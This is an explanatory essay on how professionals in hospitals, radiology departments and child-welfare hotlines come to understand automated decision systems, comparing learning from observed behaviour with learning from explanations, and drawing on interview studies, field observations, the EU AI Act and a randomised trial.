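# How professionals come to understand automated decision systems: observed behaviour and explanations

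## Two ways to learn how a decision system behaves

Hospitals, child-welfare offices, banks and courts use automated decision systems, software that scores people, flags them or recommends what to do about them. A professional usually considers the system's output alongside whatever else she knows about the case, then decides whether to accept it. To decide well, she needs some idea of how the system behaves. She can learn this by watching what it does over many cases or by reading the explanations that come with its outputs.

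Suppose a nurse on a hospital ward gets an alert that a patient is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the risk score is a list of contributing factors: a fast heart rate, a high white-cell count and a recent operation. She has now seen a hundred of these alerts, each with a list of factors.

She could have learned from the hundred alerts how often the system fires, for which sorts of patient and at what hours. If she followed patients long enough to find out what happened to them, she could also have learned how often an alert came before real trouble. Suppose that 15 of the hundred patients turned out to have sepsis. She would then know that roughly 15% of alerts on her ward are correct, without knowing anything about how the software works. She would not know how many patients developed sepsis without an alert, unless she heard about them some other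 way.

The hundred lists show her which measurements feed the score, which of them recur, and which raised it for the patient in front of her. A list can also prompt her to check something. If the top factor is a heart rate of 150 and she knows that the sensor had slipped, she can discount the alert immediately, while a tally of earlier alerts would not have given her a reason to. But the lists don't show whether any of the hundred alerts was right.

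In practice, people encounter a system's behaviour and its explanations together. If the nurse has become good at using the alerts, her skill alone doesn't show which of the two she learned from, and she may not know herself. She may even have combined the separate lists of reasons into a picture of the whole system, in which case reading explanations has become another way of observing its behaviour. To separate the effects of behaviour and explanations, researchers have to vary one while holding the other constant.

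### Mental models and explanations

The nurse's working idea of the system is her mental model. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) use the term for a user's understanding of an AI system. Users first form this understanding from instruction and refine it through experience. When nobody explains the system, people form the model from what they observe during use, according to Schrills and Franke (2020) in *How to Answer Why*. They then run the model mentally to predict what the system will do with a new input.

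Schrills and Franke distinguish three faults in such a model: a relevant element is missing, an irrelevant one is present, or the elements are connected in the wrong way. Their example is a system that classifies patients as diabetic or not. A user may not know that the system uses the time of day, which matters because meals change blood sugar. Or the user may assume that the system assesses blood glucose differently in people with diabetes, when the training data included too few of them for it to learn to do so.

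Explanations can be local or global. The list under the nurse's alert is local because it explains one output. A training leaflet that gives every input and its usual weight is a global explanation. Most lists like the nurse's are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the score.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what drives the output, and a reader can't judge this from how sensible the explanation looks. For example, a score might depend mainly on whether a doctor has already ordered a blood culture, while the list of reasons shown to her includes the fever that usually goes with such an order. The list would make medical sense but would mislead her about the software.

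The nurse may also have a performance figure from the vendor or the hospital, called stated accuracy. The 15 in a hundred she sees for herself is observed accuracy, which she can know only if she gets outcome feedback, meaning she finds out what happened to the patient. The two figures can differ without anyone being at fault, because the vendor measured other patients and may have used a different measure, such as the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert instead of the share of alerts that turned out to be sepsis.

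### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is whether the person then follows the output, adjusts to it or overrides it. They separate the two because, in a model they take from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. A nurse may trust an alert but ignore it because she has three other patients to see to, or distrust it but follow it because the ward's protocol requires her to.

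Reliance is appropriate when the person follows the system where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong. Following it where it is wrong is overreliance, which Lee and See class as misuse. They give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The opposite failure is disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

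So more trust is not better in itself. Lee and See argue that trust should match what the system can do (calibration), change noticeably when that capability changes (resolution), and attach to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole (specificity). Specificity is the hard one for the nurse. She may know quite accurately that 15 in 100 alerts are real, which helps her decide how fast to walk to the bed, but she still doesn't know which 85 to override.

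Experiments often fail to separate trust from reliance. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 user studies and found that they measured trust in two ways, by questionnaire and by how often people agreed with the system's decisions. The field calls the second measure "observed trust". Agreement is behaviour, so under Lee and See's definitions it belongs with reliance. But it measures reliance only loosely, because a nurse who would have called the doctor anyway agrees with the alert without relying on it.

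Lee and See give three bases on which trust in automation should rest: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, including its reliability, predictability and ability to serve the user's goals. Process is how it operates, that is, whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. The nurse learns mainly about performance from her hundred alerts and mainly about process from her hundred lists. Neither helps her much with purpose, because somebody has to tell her whether the hospital wanted to catch every case early or to spare its intensive-care beds.

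The division is a matter of emphasis, since Lee and See also argue that people draw inferences from one basis to another. Someone who observes a system's performance can guess at its mechanism, and someone who understands the mechanism can estimate how well the system will perform. A nurse who notices that alerts tend to follow surgery has learned something about process by watching. One who reads that the score leaves out medication can work out that it will do badly with patients whose drugs slow the heart. Much of the disagreement about explanations is about how well people can infer performance from mechanism. If professionals can use an explanation to predict where a system will fail, it could spare them a long and possibly harmful period of learning from experience. If they mostly can't, they will have an account of the system but still need that experience.

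### Four senses of "understanding"

Saying that the nurse understands the system can mean that she knows how it computes its score, can predict its outputs, knows when it fails, or feels that she understands it. Researchers have used "understand" in all four senses, and measuring each one requires a different kind of study.

To find out whether people know how a model computes, researchers have them describe it. Hoffman and colleagues list several ways to do this. Users can think aloud during a task, draw a diagram of the system, teach it back to the experimenter or look for errors in a faulty account of it. The researcher can then break the user's account into concepts and relations and calculate what share of those in an expert's account it includes. Schrills and Franke propose a stricter version, in which participants watch a mock-up medical system classify a series of patients, then choose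 from a menu the if-then rules they think it follows. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they can score the answers exactly. With a neural network, there may be no known set of rules to score against. In a less demanding test, which Rong and colleagues call a feature importance query, participants only identify which inputs the model uses.

Prediction is easier to score. In the standard task, forward simulation, a participant sees a new input and predicts the system's output. The share of cases she gets right measures the system's simulatability for her. This score has to be compared with a baseline, because if the software flags one patient in twenty, a person who always answers "no alert" scores 95 percent without knowing anything about the system. In variants of the task, the participant picks which of several cases will get the highest score, says whether raising one input would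 raise the output, or changes the inputs until the output flips (counterfactual simulation). Even a high score doesn't show that she understands the system in the first sense. If orders for blood cultures trigger the alert, a nurse who thinks that fever triggers it will predict well as long as doctors order cultures for everyone with a fever, but badly once they stop. Schrills and Franke point out that a low score doesn't show which part of the mental model is wrong.

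Knowing when the system fails is a different skill from predicting its output, and it matters most for the patient. It requires comparing the output with the truth, whereas forward simulation compares it only with the participant's guess. The nurse could predict every alert without knowing which ones are false. She could also have learned that alerts on patients just back from surgery are usually false, without being able to say which of those patients will set one off. Researchers test this skill directly with failure prediction, in which participants say whether the system has got a given case wrong. They test it indirectly by counting how often people follow right outputs and how often they follow wrong ones. The second method is closer to the job, but its results also depend on what people know about the case, their workload and their habits.

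The feeling of understanding is the easiest of the four to measure. Participants rate statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm", or fill in a scale of explanation satisfaction, which Hoffman and colleagues define as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The feeling matters in its own right, since it may determine whether professionals tolerate the software, but it is weak evidence of the other three. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people can overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that doing well on one kind of test does not necessarily mean doing well on another. They therefore recommend using more than one kind.

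Studies often ask people to rate their understanding of a system without testing it. In the survey by Rong and colleagues, 22 studies measured subjective understanding and 25 measured objective understanding with some kind of task. Only nine did both, so 13 collected ratings without a test.

### Why explanations came to be expected

The demand for reasons is older than machine learning. Hoffman and colleagues quote an account of early medical expert systems, which applied rules that specialists had written down. The systems' developers soon found that doctors would not accept a diagnosis without an explanation, so they built the first programs that explained their conclusions. This was fairly natural in the 1970s and 1980s because the programs could output their own rules and goals in words.

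Systems that learn from data removed that option. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) write that a decision maker could follow a simple statistical model and defend it to executives, shareholders and regulators, but could no longer do either with a deep neural network. They wrote their review for the explainable-AI programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up in about 2016.

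Law pushed in the same direction. Rong and colleagues report that the studies in their survey often cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law of 2016, because of a long debate over whether it contains a "right to explanation". The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit. Article 13, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers (the organisations that use them, here the hospital) can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The makers must also provide clear and complete instructions for use. Neither requirement mentions a list of factors beside each alert. Article 14, on human oversight, adds that the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits and to override it. The Act therefore uses transparency as a means to something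 close to appropriate reliance by professionals.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed their start without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

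Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not to the nurse. According to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), the right applies when the deployer based the decision on a high-risk Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The affected person can then ask the deployer for the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The postponement doesn't name Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, and that rule starts only in December 2027.

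## What professionals report about learning to use a system

Clinicians at one American hospital who had worked with a sepsis alert for months said they didn't fully understand the software behind it, and they didn't think that knowing its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. The drafters of the AI Act, by contrast, assumed that professionals have to interpret a system's output to use it properly.

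### A sepsis alert learned on the ward

In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at this 285-bed non-teaching hospital in the north-eastern United States between October 2018 and April 2019. The alert comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic health record. All 20 had used TREWS for at least six months.

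They had previously used a cruder alert, which fired whenever a patient met two criteria for a body-wide inflammatory response and one for organ dysfunction, and kept firing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. One physician remembered it prompting for another lactate test "every time you'd open the patient's chart". All 20 preferred TREWS, which had learned from past patients which combinations of history and symptoms signal risk, but most couldn't say how its logic differed from the old alert's. They often attributed the improvement to the larger number of measurements TREWS used, and some believed that it checked readings against fixed thresholds, as the old alert had done. In Schrills and Franke's terms, those who believed this had connected the elements of their mental model in the wrong way.

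None of this stopped the clinicians from using TREWS. One physician thought it would be "more than enough" for clinicians to know that it was a machine learning tool that does data mining. The clinicians said they had learned how it operated by observing it in different scenarios and with different types of patient.

This is very direct testimony that clinicians learn by watching the system, but it includes little detail about what they learned. Henry and colleagues report no example of a pattern that a clinician had noticed, such as a type of patient who sets off false alerts. They also did not test whether anyone could predict an alert or recognise a wrong one. The clinicians may have learned a good deal about when TREWS fails, or they may mainly have become comfortable with it.

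The clinicians also had help from the deployment team, which met them before the launch to explain how it had developed and validated the alert, what types of information the software used and how to work the interface. These users therefore had a global explanation before they saw their first alert. After the launch, the team continued to attend staff meetings and answer questions. Many clinicians said they used TREWS because a colleague or department head had endorsed it, or because they had seen descriptions of its validation. An emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled "the patients that I'm treating". Another clinician wanted to know the motivation behind the tool, which Lee and See call purpose, because using it meant "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool".

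TREWS also offered local explanations. Its page listed the measurements in the model and put a star beside the most important ones for the patient. The software identified these by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changed. Users saw the stars without any numbers or ranking, and had little time to explore them. So these clinicians mostly hadn't studied the explanations, rather than having studied them and found them useless.

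The timing of the alerts probably did more for their trust than the stars. After feedback from clinicians, the developers delayed TREWS alerts until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Doctors could then examine the patient and find something to confirm or contradict the alert. Physicians valued this highly, and one said the software "can't help you with what it can't see". Henry and colleagues think the delay likely contributed to acceptance. It must also have made TREWS easier to learn about, because a doctor who can check an alert on the spot learns something about the system as well as the patient.

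The interviewers also asked what would persuade clinicians to act on an alert before any symptoms appeared. Interviewees named clinical trial evidence, or personal experience of patients who turned out to have sepsis after someone had dismissed their alerts. Both are evidence of how well the system performs, and nobody seems to have asked for a better explanation of why the alert fired.

These interviews have several limitations. They cover one system at one hospital, and Henry and colleagues accept that its warm reception may be untypical. The interviewees had used TREWS for six months and answered an invitation to talk about it, so the sample probably misses those who disliked it most. The authors also had ties to the product. Henry and Saria had published an early version of the score in 2015, and the paper lists a company, Bayesian Health, among its authors' affiliations. People can also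 be wrong about what taught them something, especially when they have had briefings, endorsements and months of practice all at once.

### Radiologists and unexplained marks

Watching professionals at work avoids some of these problems. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months, they observed for more than 500 hours, took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

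Three departments there used AI tools for lung cancer, breast cancer and children's bone age. All three tools were neural networks with good published results, and none explained its output. Radiologists had to form their own judgment before looking at the tool's output. The software stayed the same throughout, because US rules allow changes only through newly approved versions, so anyone learning how it behaved was always working with the same system.

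In most cases Lebovitz and colleagues observed, the tool disagreed with the radiologist. This made radiologists in all three departments less certain, since they couldn't tell why it disagreed. Only the chest radiologists, who were looking for lung cancer, regularly used the results in their final diagnosis.

The radiologists were looking for nodules, which appear as small white circles on a CT scan. A single scan may contain hundreds of similar circles that are normal tissue or bone. The AI tool drew a ring around each spot it classed as a nodule. When it ringed a spot they had passed over, the radiologists zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan to distinguish a nodule, which stops abruptly, from a blood vessel, which continues from slice to slice. They changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, then opened the patient's earlier scans to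 see whether it had changed. Finally, they accepted the mark, rejected it or revised their opinion to take account of it. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another attributed two marks to bits of bone "protruding from the chest", which can look like nodules.

Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", and it doesn't fit neatly under observed behaviour or explanation. The radiologists never found out why the software had circled a spot. One asked how it knew "that this is a nodule, but this isn't", and nobody could tell her. They weren't mainly studying the system's behaviour over many cases either, because each check concerned one patient and would have worked just as well on their first day with the tool. I'd call it verification, because they treated the mark as a claim about the patient and tested it against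 evidence the tool had not supplied.

 

The professionals came up with these reasons themselves. Protruding bone was a sensible reading of the scan, and it may also have caused the software's error, but the radiologist had no way to confirm that it had.

Professionals can still learn how a system behaves by verifying its outputs. A radiologist can judge each of the tool's marks within minutes, while the patient's outcome may take years to emerge. Over hundreds of scans, she gets a sense of how often the marks are useful. One radiologist, without the tool during an outage, put a case aside and chased a technician for the results because "every now and then it picks up something real". But this learning depends on the user's own judgement, so a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a real nodule will count a correct mark as a false one.

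The breast radiologists had similar marks on their images but did almost none of this. They read images from more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each patient. When the tool marked something they had already judged normal, they glanced at it and moved on. They had also learned by watching the tool. After years of seeing it mark old scars and stable calcifications, they had concluded that it flagged everything and wasn't worth their time.

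The radiologists may have been right, but they had little feedback. One radiologist exclaimed when she saw that the tool had not marked a spot for which her colleague had called the patient back. She then looked at the new images and judged the spot benign herself. The tool may have been correct not to mark it, and Lebovitz and colleagues saw other call-backs end in benign judgments. But the radiologists didn't treat a missing mark as a reason to leave a worrying spot alone, so false marks could annoy them, while they gave the tool little credit for the areas it left unmarked.

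In the bone-age department, radiologists compared an X-ray of a child's hand with textbook images for ages one year apart. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", a precision they couldn't match or make sense of, and its answers roughly matched theirs in only about a third of cases. One radiologist said they might disagree with the tool if it was using the wrist bones. A colleague asked whether it used them at all, and neither knew. Usually the radiologists went back to the same X-ray and textbook, found nothing new and kept their original answer. Unlike a ring on a scan, the tool's answer didn't show them where to look, and a single X-ray gave them little to search.

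Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published papers that the bone-age algorithm could produce maps of the image areas that mattered most to its answer. Such an explanation could have settled a specific question here, but the hospital hadn't installed the maps.

All three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity alone can't explain why the departments differed. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists interrogate a tool when it can reduce their uncertainty, when they have time and when their other equipment gives them enough to check it against. They also reject the view of an AI research leader at Urbanside, who thought that explanations were unnecessary as long as users saw that a tool performed well. All three tools had good published figures, yet two departments largely ignored their output. This is a fair objection to relying on stated accuracy, but a weaker one to relying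 on observed accuracy, because the breast radiologists had seen their tool mark too much. Nobody had long-term outcomes for the patients, so it is unknown whether the chest radiologists' extra work led to better diagnoses.

### Working out a child-welfare score

Some professionals go further and experiment on the system. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports on about 37.5 hours of observations and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors at the child-maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016 these workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to score each reported case from 1 to 20. A high score means a high risk that the child will later go into foster care. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and the supervisor decides. The supervisor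 has to file an override with written reasons to turn away a case that scores 18 or more.

The county published documentation about the tool online but deliberately told its own workers very little, because the designers feared that staff who knew the inputs would manipulate them. The screen shows workers a number or a message requiring a particular decision, and they remembered being trained only in how to run the tool. One screener who had used it for years asked the interviewer what it was based on.

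The workers taught themselves to use the tool. Screeners read a family's history and bet with one another on the score before running it. This is forward simulation, done for fun, and they could check the answer immediately. They also discussed scores that puzzled them. Some ran controlled comparisons by leaving a relative out of the calculation, noting the score, then putting the relative back and running it again. Such a comparison is more informative than a lucky guess because only one thing has changed. But the tool reads from saved records, so workers could change only small details without spoiling the file.

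Kawakami and colleagues could compare the workers' beliefs with the county's documentation, which makes this study unusually informative. Much of what the workers believed was right. Repeated referrals do raise the score, as do younger victims and larger numbers of parents and alleged perpetrators. But they got several things wrong:

- They thought that more people in a report always meant a higher score. In fact the number of children lowers it.
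- They thought that a family's welfare records raised the score. The tool had stopped using those records in November 2018.
- Some thought that the type of allegation made little or no difference. The tool had taken it into account since 2018.

The mistake about children is easy to understand. Reports on large families probably include more adults, who raise the score, so the total can rise with household size even though children lower it. Someone who sees only the scores will find it hard to separate the two effects. The other mistakes may have been correct beliefs that went out of date, since several of the workers had used the tool from the start and would not have seen on the screen that it had changed.

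Workers could correct a mistaken belief about the score by experimenting. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then reran a case that had an old truancy allegation and new ones of neglect and substance abuse, and the score went up. Other surprises did not help workers understand the tool. A supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like that led some workers to regard the tool as unreliable, and one screener compared using it to "religious faith".

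The workers' theories affected their decisions. When parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other, screeners reasoned that the repeated referrals had raised the score, so they gave the score less weight. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation counted, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when filling in the form, so as not to raise the score unfairly. The county had hoped to prevent this by not telling staff how the score worked.

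Workers learned what moves the score through all these methods. They couldn't learn whether a score was right, because the tool predicts events over the following two years and screeners decide that day, before any outcome is known. Instead, they judged scores against the allegations and what they had heard on the phone. Some also thought two-year risk was the wrong thing to predict, since they saw their job as protecting children from immediate danger.

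Management also influenced how closely workers followed the score. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgment because an analytics team was monitoring how often they overrode scores.

The workers had taught themselves about the tool but still felt that they did not know enough. Eight of the 13 wanted to learn which factors it used and how it weighted them. One said that with more insight into how the tool reached its score, "I'd pay more attention". Several asked for a screen on which they could change inputs and see how the score changed, so that they could properly run the experiments they were already improvising.

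Dutch clinicians also seem to learn about AI systems by experimenting with them in practice. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The paper describes how clinicians develop a lay expertise tied to their own setting through this experimentation. These clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to act on an output within their existing workflow, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance metrics.

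### Clinicians shown a prototype

Explanations play a larger role in three other interview studies from 2026. In all three, clinicians commented on a system they had never used with patients.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The researchers showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's condition will trigger the hospital's early-warning score. Each prediction came with two lists of three contributing factors, each generated by a different explanation method. For one patient, the vital sign that had set off the alarm came first in only one of the lists.

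The clinicians valued explanations, particularly for complex or unfamiliar cases, but they weren't much bothered that the lists conflicted. Three said that different evidence could lead to the same decision, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong with the patient. A neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth", which is a judgment of the list's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

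Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations are critical for initial trust and matter less as users gain experience of the tool. This would reconcile their interviews with those of Henry and colleagues. Eleven of the 14 participants said that trust would come from things like repeated exposure, consistent performance and reflection on outcomes, but none of the 14 had gone through that process with an AI tool. Eleven had used only decision-support software without AI, and the other three worked with paper charts. The interviews lasted an hour at most. The claim about trust over time is therefore a forecast, which Rahman and colleagues support with an existing theory of how trust in AI develops. The tolerance for conflicting explanations needs similar caution, because the researchers chose only cases in which the prediction was correct, so nobody had to use an explanation to catch an error.

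Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German professionals, 12 of them cardiologists, a mock-up of a system that warns of worsening heart failure. They explained the same prediction for the same patient in three ways. A bar chart, made with a feature-attribution method called SHAP, showed how much each laboratory value contributed to the predicted risk. A table of counterfactuals showed changes in the values that would have lowered that risk. A short rule gave two conditions under which the model predicts high risk.

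Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the bar chart first, largely because they could read it quickly. Ten said that it agreed with their clinical experience, and one said it matched "what I would have guessed at first glance". Such agreement is reassuring, but it teaches a cardiologist little. An internist complained about the two-condition rule for the same reason, saying "I already knew that." Six participants misread the table as a series of measurements over time.

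Everyone in the study thought explanations made the tool more valuable. But five of them said that trust takes a long time to build and depends on continuous use, which explanations can support but not replace. A single mock-up leaves out this continuous use.

*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study with 16 staff members at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The participants tried a prototype that showed three example patients, at low, medium and high risk, and the features behind each risk level. Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians' trust is conditional and develops over time, and that explanations and a clear link to action are critical for turning predictions into care. However, participants could learn very little about the model's performance from the prototype,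 because the model wasn't running and the researchers had told them that the risk levels were illustrations, not real predictions for those patients.

Prototype sessions almost inevitably make explanations look important, because participants can read the system's reasons and say whether they make sense, but have no record of its correct and incorrect outputs to discuss. Some participants notice that this record is missing. In *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, obstetricians and midwives in Britain's National Health Service discussed a system for monitoring labour that no hospital was yet trialling, and they wanted to verify its reliability for themselves.

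### Does daily use explain the difference?

In the prototype studies, people who had never used the system asked for explanations, while the TREWS clinicians, who used theirs every day, found they could do without them. The other daily users did not, so daily use alone doesn't account for the difference.

| Who | Experience of the system | Could they check an output themselves? | Did they want reasons? |
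|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS clinicians (Henry and colleagues) | At least six months | Yes, at the bedside | Some were curious, but didn't expect it to change decisions |
| Chest radiologists (Lebovitz and colleagues) | Tool in place for years | Yes, on a detailed CT scan | Yes, but they managed without |
| Breast radiologists (Lebovitz and colleagues) | Tool in place for years | Partly, in under three minutes | Yes, and they mostly ignored the tool |
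| Bone-age radiologists (Lebovitz and colleagues) | Tool installed in 2018 | Hardly, from one X-ray | Yes |
| Hotline workers (Kawakami and colleagues) | Up to about five years | Partly, from calls and records | Yes, most of them |
| Intensive care, cardiology and HIV staff | One session with a prototype | No, they had only example cases | Yes |

The hotline workers still wanted reasons after years of using the system, which suggests that use alone does not stop people wanting them. Experience seems to have made their questions more specific. They asked whether a dead relative could affect the score, while a newcomer might ask how the score works. Watching the tool disagree with them led the bone-age radiologists to ask an equally specific question about the wrist.

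Whether professionals could check an output fits the pattern better. They managed without reasons from the software when they could settle the matter by examining the patient or the scan, but otherwise they kept asking for reasons or gave up on the tool. This would also explain why the TREWS clinicians became more demanding when discussing alerts that come before symptoms.

Still, these are only a handful of workplaces that also differ in other ways. The TREWS team briefed its users and answered their questions, while Allegheny County withheld information from its workers and monitored their overrides. People may ask for whatever they haven't been given. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to interview the same people about the same tool before they start using it and again some months later, which none of these studies did.

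### Wanting explanations and using them

Even people who ask for an explanation may not read it when they get one. TREWS is the only system here that offered its daily users reasons for individual outputs, and those users said they had little time for them. Henry and colleagues cite earlier research in which primary care clinicians also lacked the time to engage deeply with a treatment recommender, and trust formed mostly outside the moment of use. The breast radiologists wanted to know what their tool was pointing at, but they probably could not have fitted an answer into three minutes along with everything else. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that explanations generally take effort to interpret, while hospitals often buy AI to save time.

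Participants in the prototype studies anticipated some of this. Half of the Australian clinicians wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. One nurse began asking for an explanation, then stopped to wonder, "do you want the explanation?" Several of the German cardiologists proposed showing a bar chart by default, with more detail available by clicking when a prediction didn't convince them.

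In nearly every study, professionals wanted reasons mainly when the system contradicted them. The chest radiologists moved on quickly when the tool agreed with them, and the hotline workers conferred when a score of 19 came with allegations that seemed minor. An Australian doctor wanted to know what in the patient's profile had made the tool perform "in such a different way to what I was thinking". So a low rate of use doesn't prove that explanations are worthless, because a clinician might ignore 95 of 100 lists of factors and need the other five.

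Whether the list would help her then depends on what it contains. In one case at the hotline, a high score seemed to come mainly from the records of a father whom the screener knew to be in jail and out of contact with the child. The workers overrode the score, but they had to guess that his records had raised it. A line on the screen naming those records as the main factor would have confirmed the guess, provided that it accurately described how the model produced the score. The heart-failure rule that an internist already knew would not have helped anyone decide between the model's prediction and their own judgement.

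## What professionals do with deployed systems

During the screening tool's first 17 months at the Allegheny County hotline, a software fault showed workers the wrong risk score for some calls, and it was discovered only later. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the county's records to test whether workers had followed the wrong scores as readily as the right ones, which interviews can't do.

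### Wrong scores at the child-welfare hotline

Because of the fault, the tool sometimes read a zero in place of the actual value in a family's administrative records, so a family with a long history could get the score of a family with a shorter history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated each score and compared it with the one on the worker's screen. The two were usually equal or close. The data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015, 19 months before the launch, to December 2017, excluding those in which workers had no discretion.

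Workers paid attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, but it chose different ones afterwards. Among families whose correct score was high enough that workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn the call away, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, with a jump in the month of the launch.

But workers did not rely only on the displayed score. When it was 11 to 15 and the correct score was higher, they investigated almost 60% of the families, compared with about 30% when a score in that range was correct or too high. At the top of the scale, they investigated 66% of all families whose displayed score required a supervisor's approval, but 57% of those whose score was that high by mistake. Lower down, they treated scores that were too high much like correct ones.

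The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. In the 11 to 15 range, the social workers who visited accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

One explanation is that workers had learned what score to expect. The screeners who later bet on scores before running the tool had such expectations, and a score of 12 for a family with years of referrals might have looked wrong to them. But workers could have done all this without knowing how the tool behaves. They had the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct values for entries the tool misread as zero. A worker who saw six earlier referrals there had a reason to investigate regardless of the score.

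The data can't fully separate these explanations, but workers' knowledge of the case could account for most of the pattern. Before the tool existed, workers already investigated 58% of the families who would have scored at the top, compared with 45% overall. They would therefore have investigated a larger share of the families with higher correct scores even without the tool. They also don't seem to have noticed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the values it was using, but add that this could also have discouraged them from opening the original records. For example, a worker who knew that a family had been referred before would see that "earlier referrals: 0" was wrong, but a worker who didn't know the family would be misled.

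Among families whose correct score was in the top range, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Yet the county investigated more of these families after the tool's launch than before, which is harder to explain. Perhaps having the tool changed how workers read the files. A randomised trial in Colorado gives that idea some support.

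### A randomised trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on 4,681 children whose families came to the attention of one county's child protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers randomly assigned each household to one of two groups. For one group, the team deciding whether to investigate could look up a risk score for each child, while for the other the tool hid the scores. Teams had about five members, drawn from about 170 workers, and had to decide unanimously.

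Like Allegheny County's score, this one ran from 1 to 20 and predicted placement in foster care. It summarised past records, nearly all of which workers could look up themselves, and did not use the new allegation. Workers knew what went into the score and what it predicted, but the tool didn't show why a particular child's score was high or low.

Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available. But the share of children they investigated barely varied with the score, whether or not they could see it, and the total number of investigations didn't change. Anyone measuring reliance by how often decisions agreed with the score would have concluded that the teams ignored the tool.

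Children in the group with scores nevertheless had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

Grimon and Mills attribute the improvement to teams choosing better which families to investigate. With the tool, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate came to less harm later. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings and custody more often, and used more words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation added. For 11% of the children assigned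 to the tool, teams tried to look up the score but couldn't because it was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as the control group, which suggests that the score itself mattered and that a reminder to be careful would not have been enough.

If teams had needed months of watching the tool before they could use it well, its benefit should have grown during the trial. To check this, Grimon and Mills divided the children into four equal groups by date of first referral. Harm fell by similar amounts in the first three groups but didn't fall in the last, possibly because the hospital data covered only a short period after those referrals. The estimates are imprecise. The same workers also handled cases with and without scores, so anything they learned from the tool could have helped the control children too, which would have reduced the measured difference.

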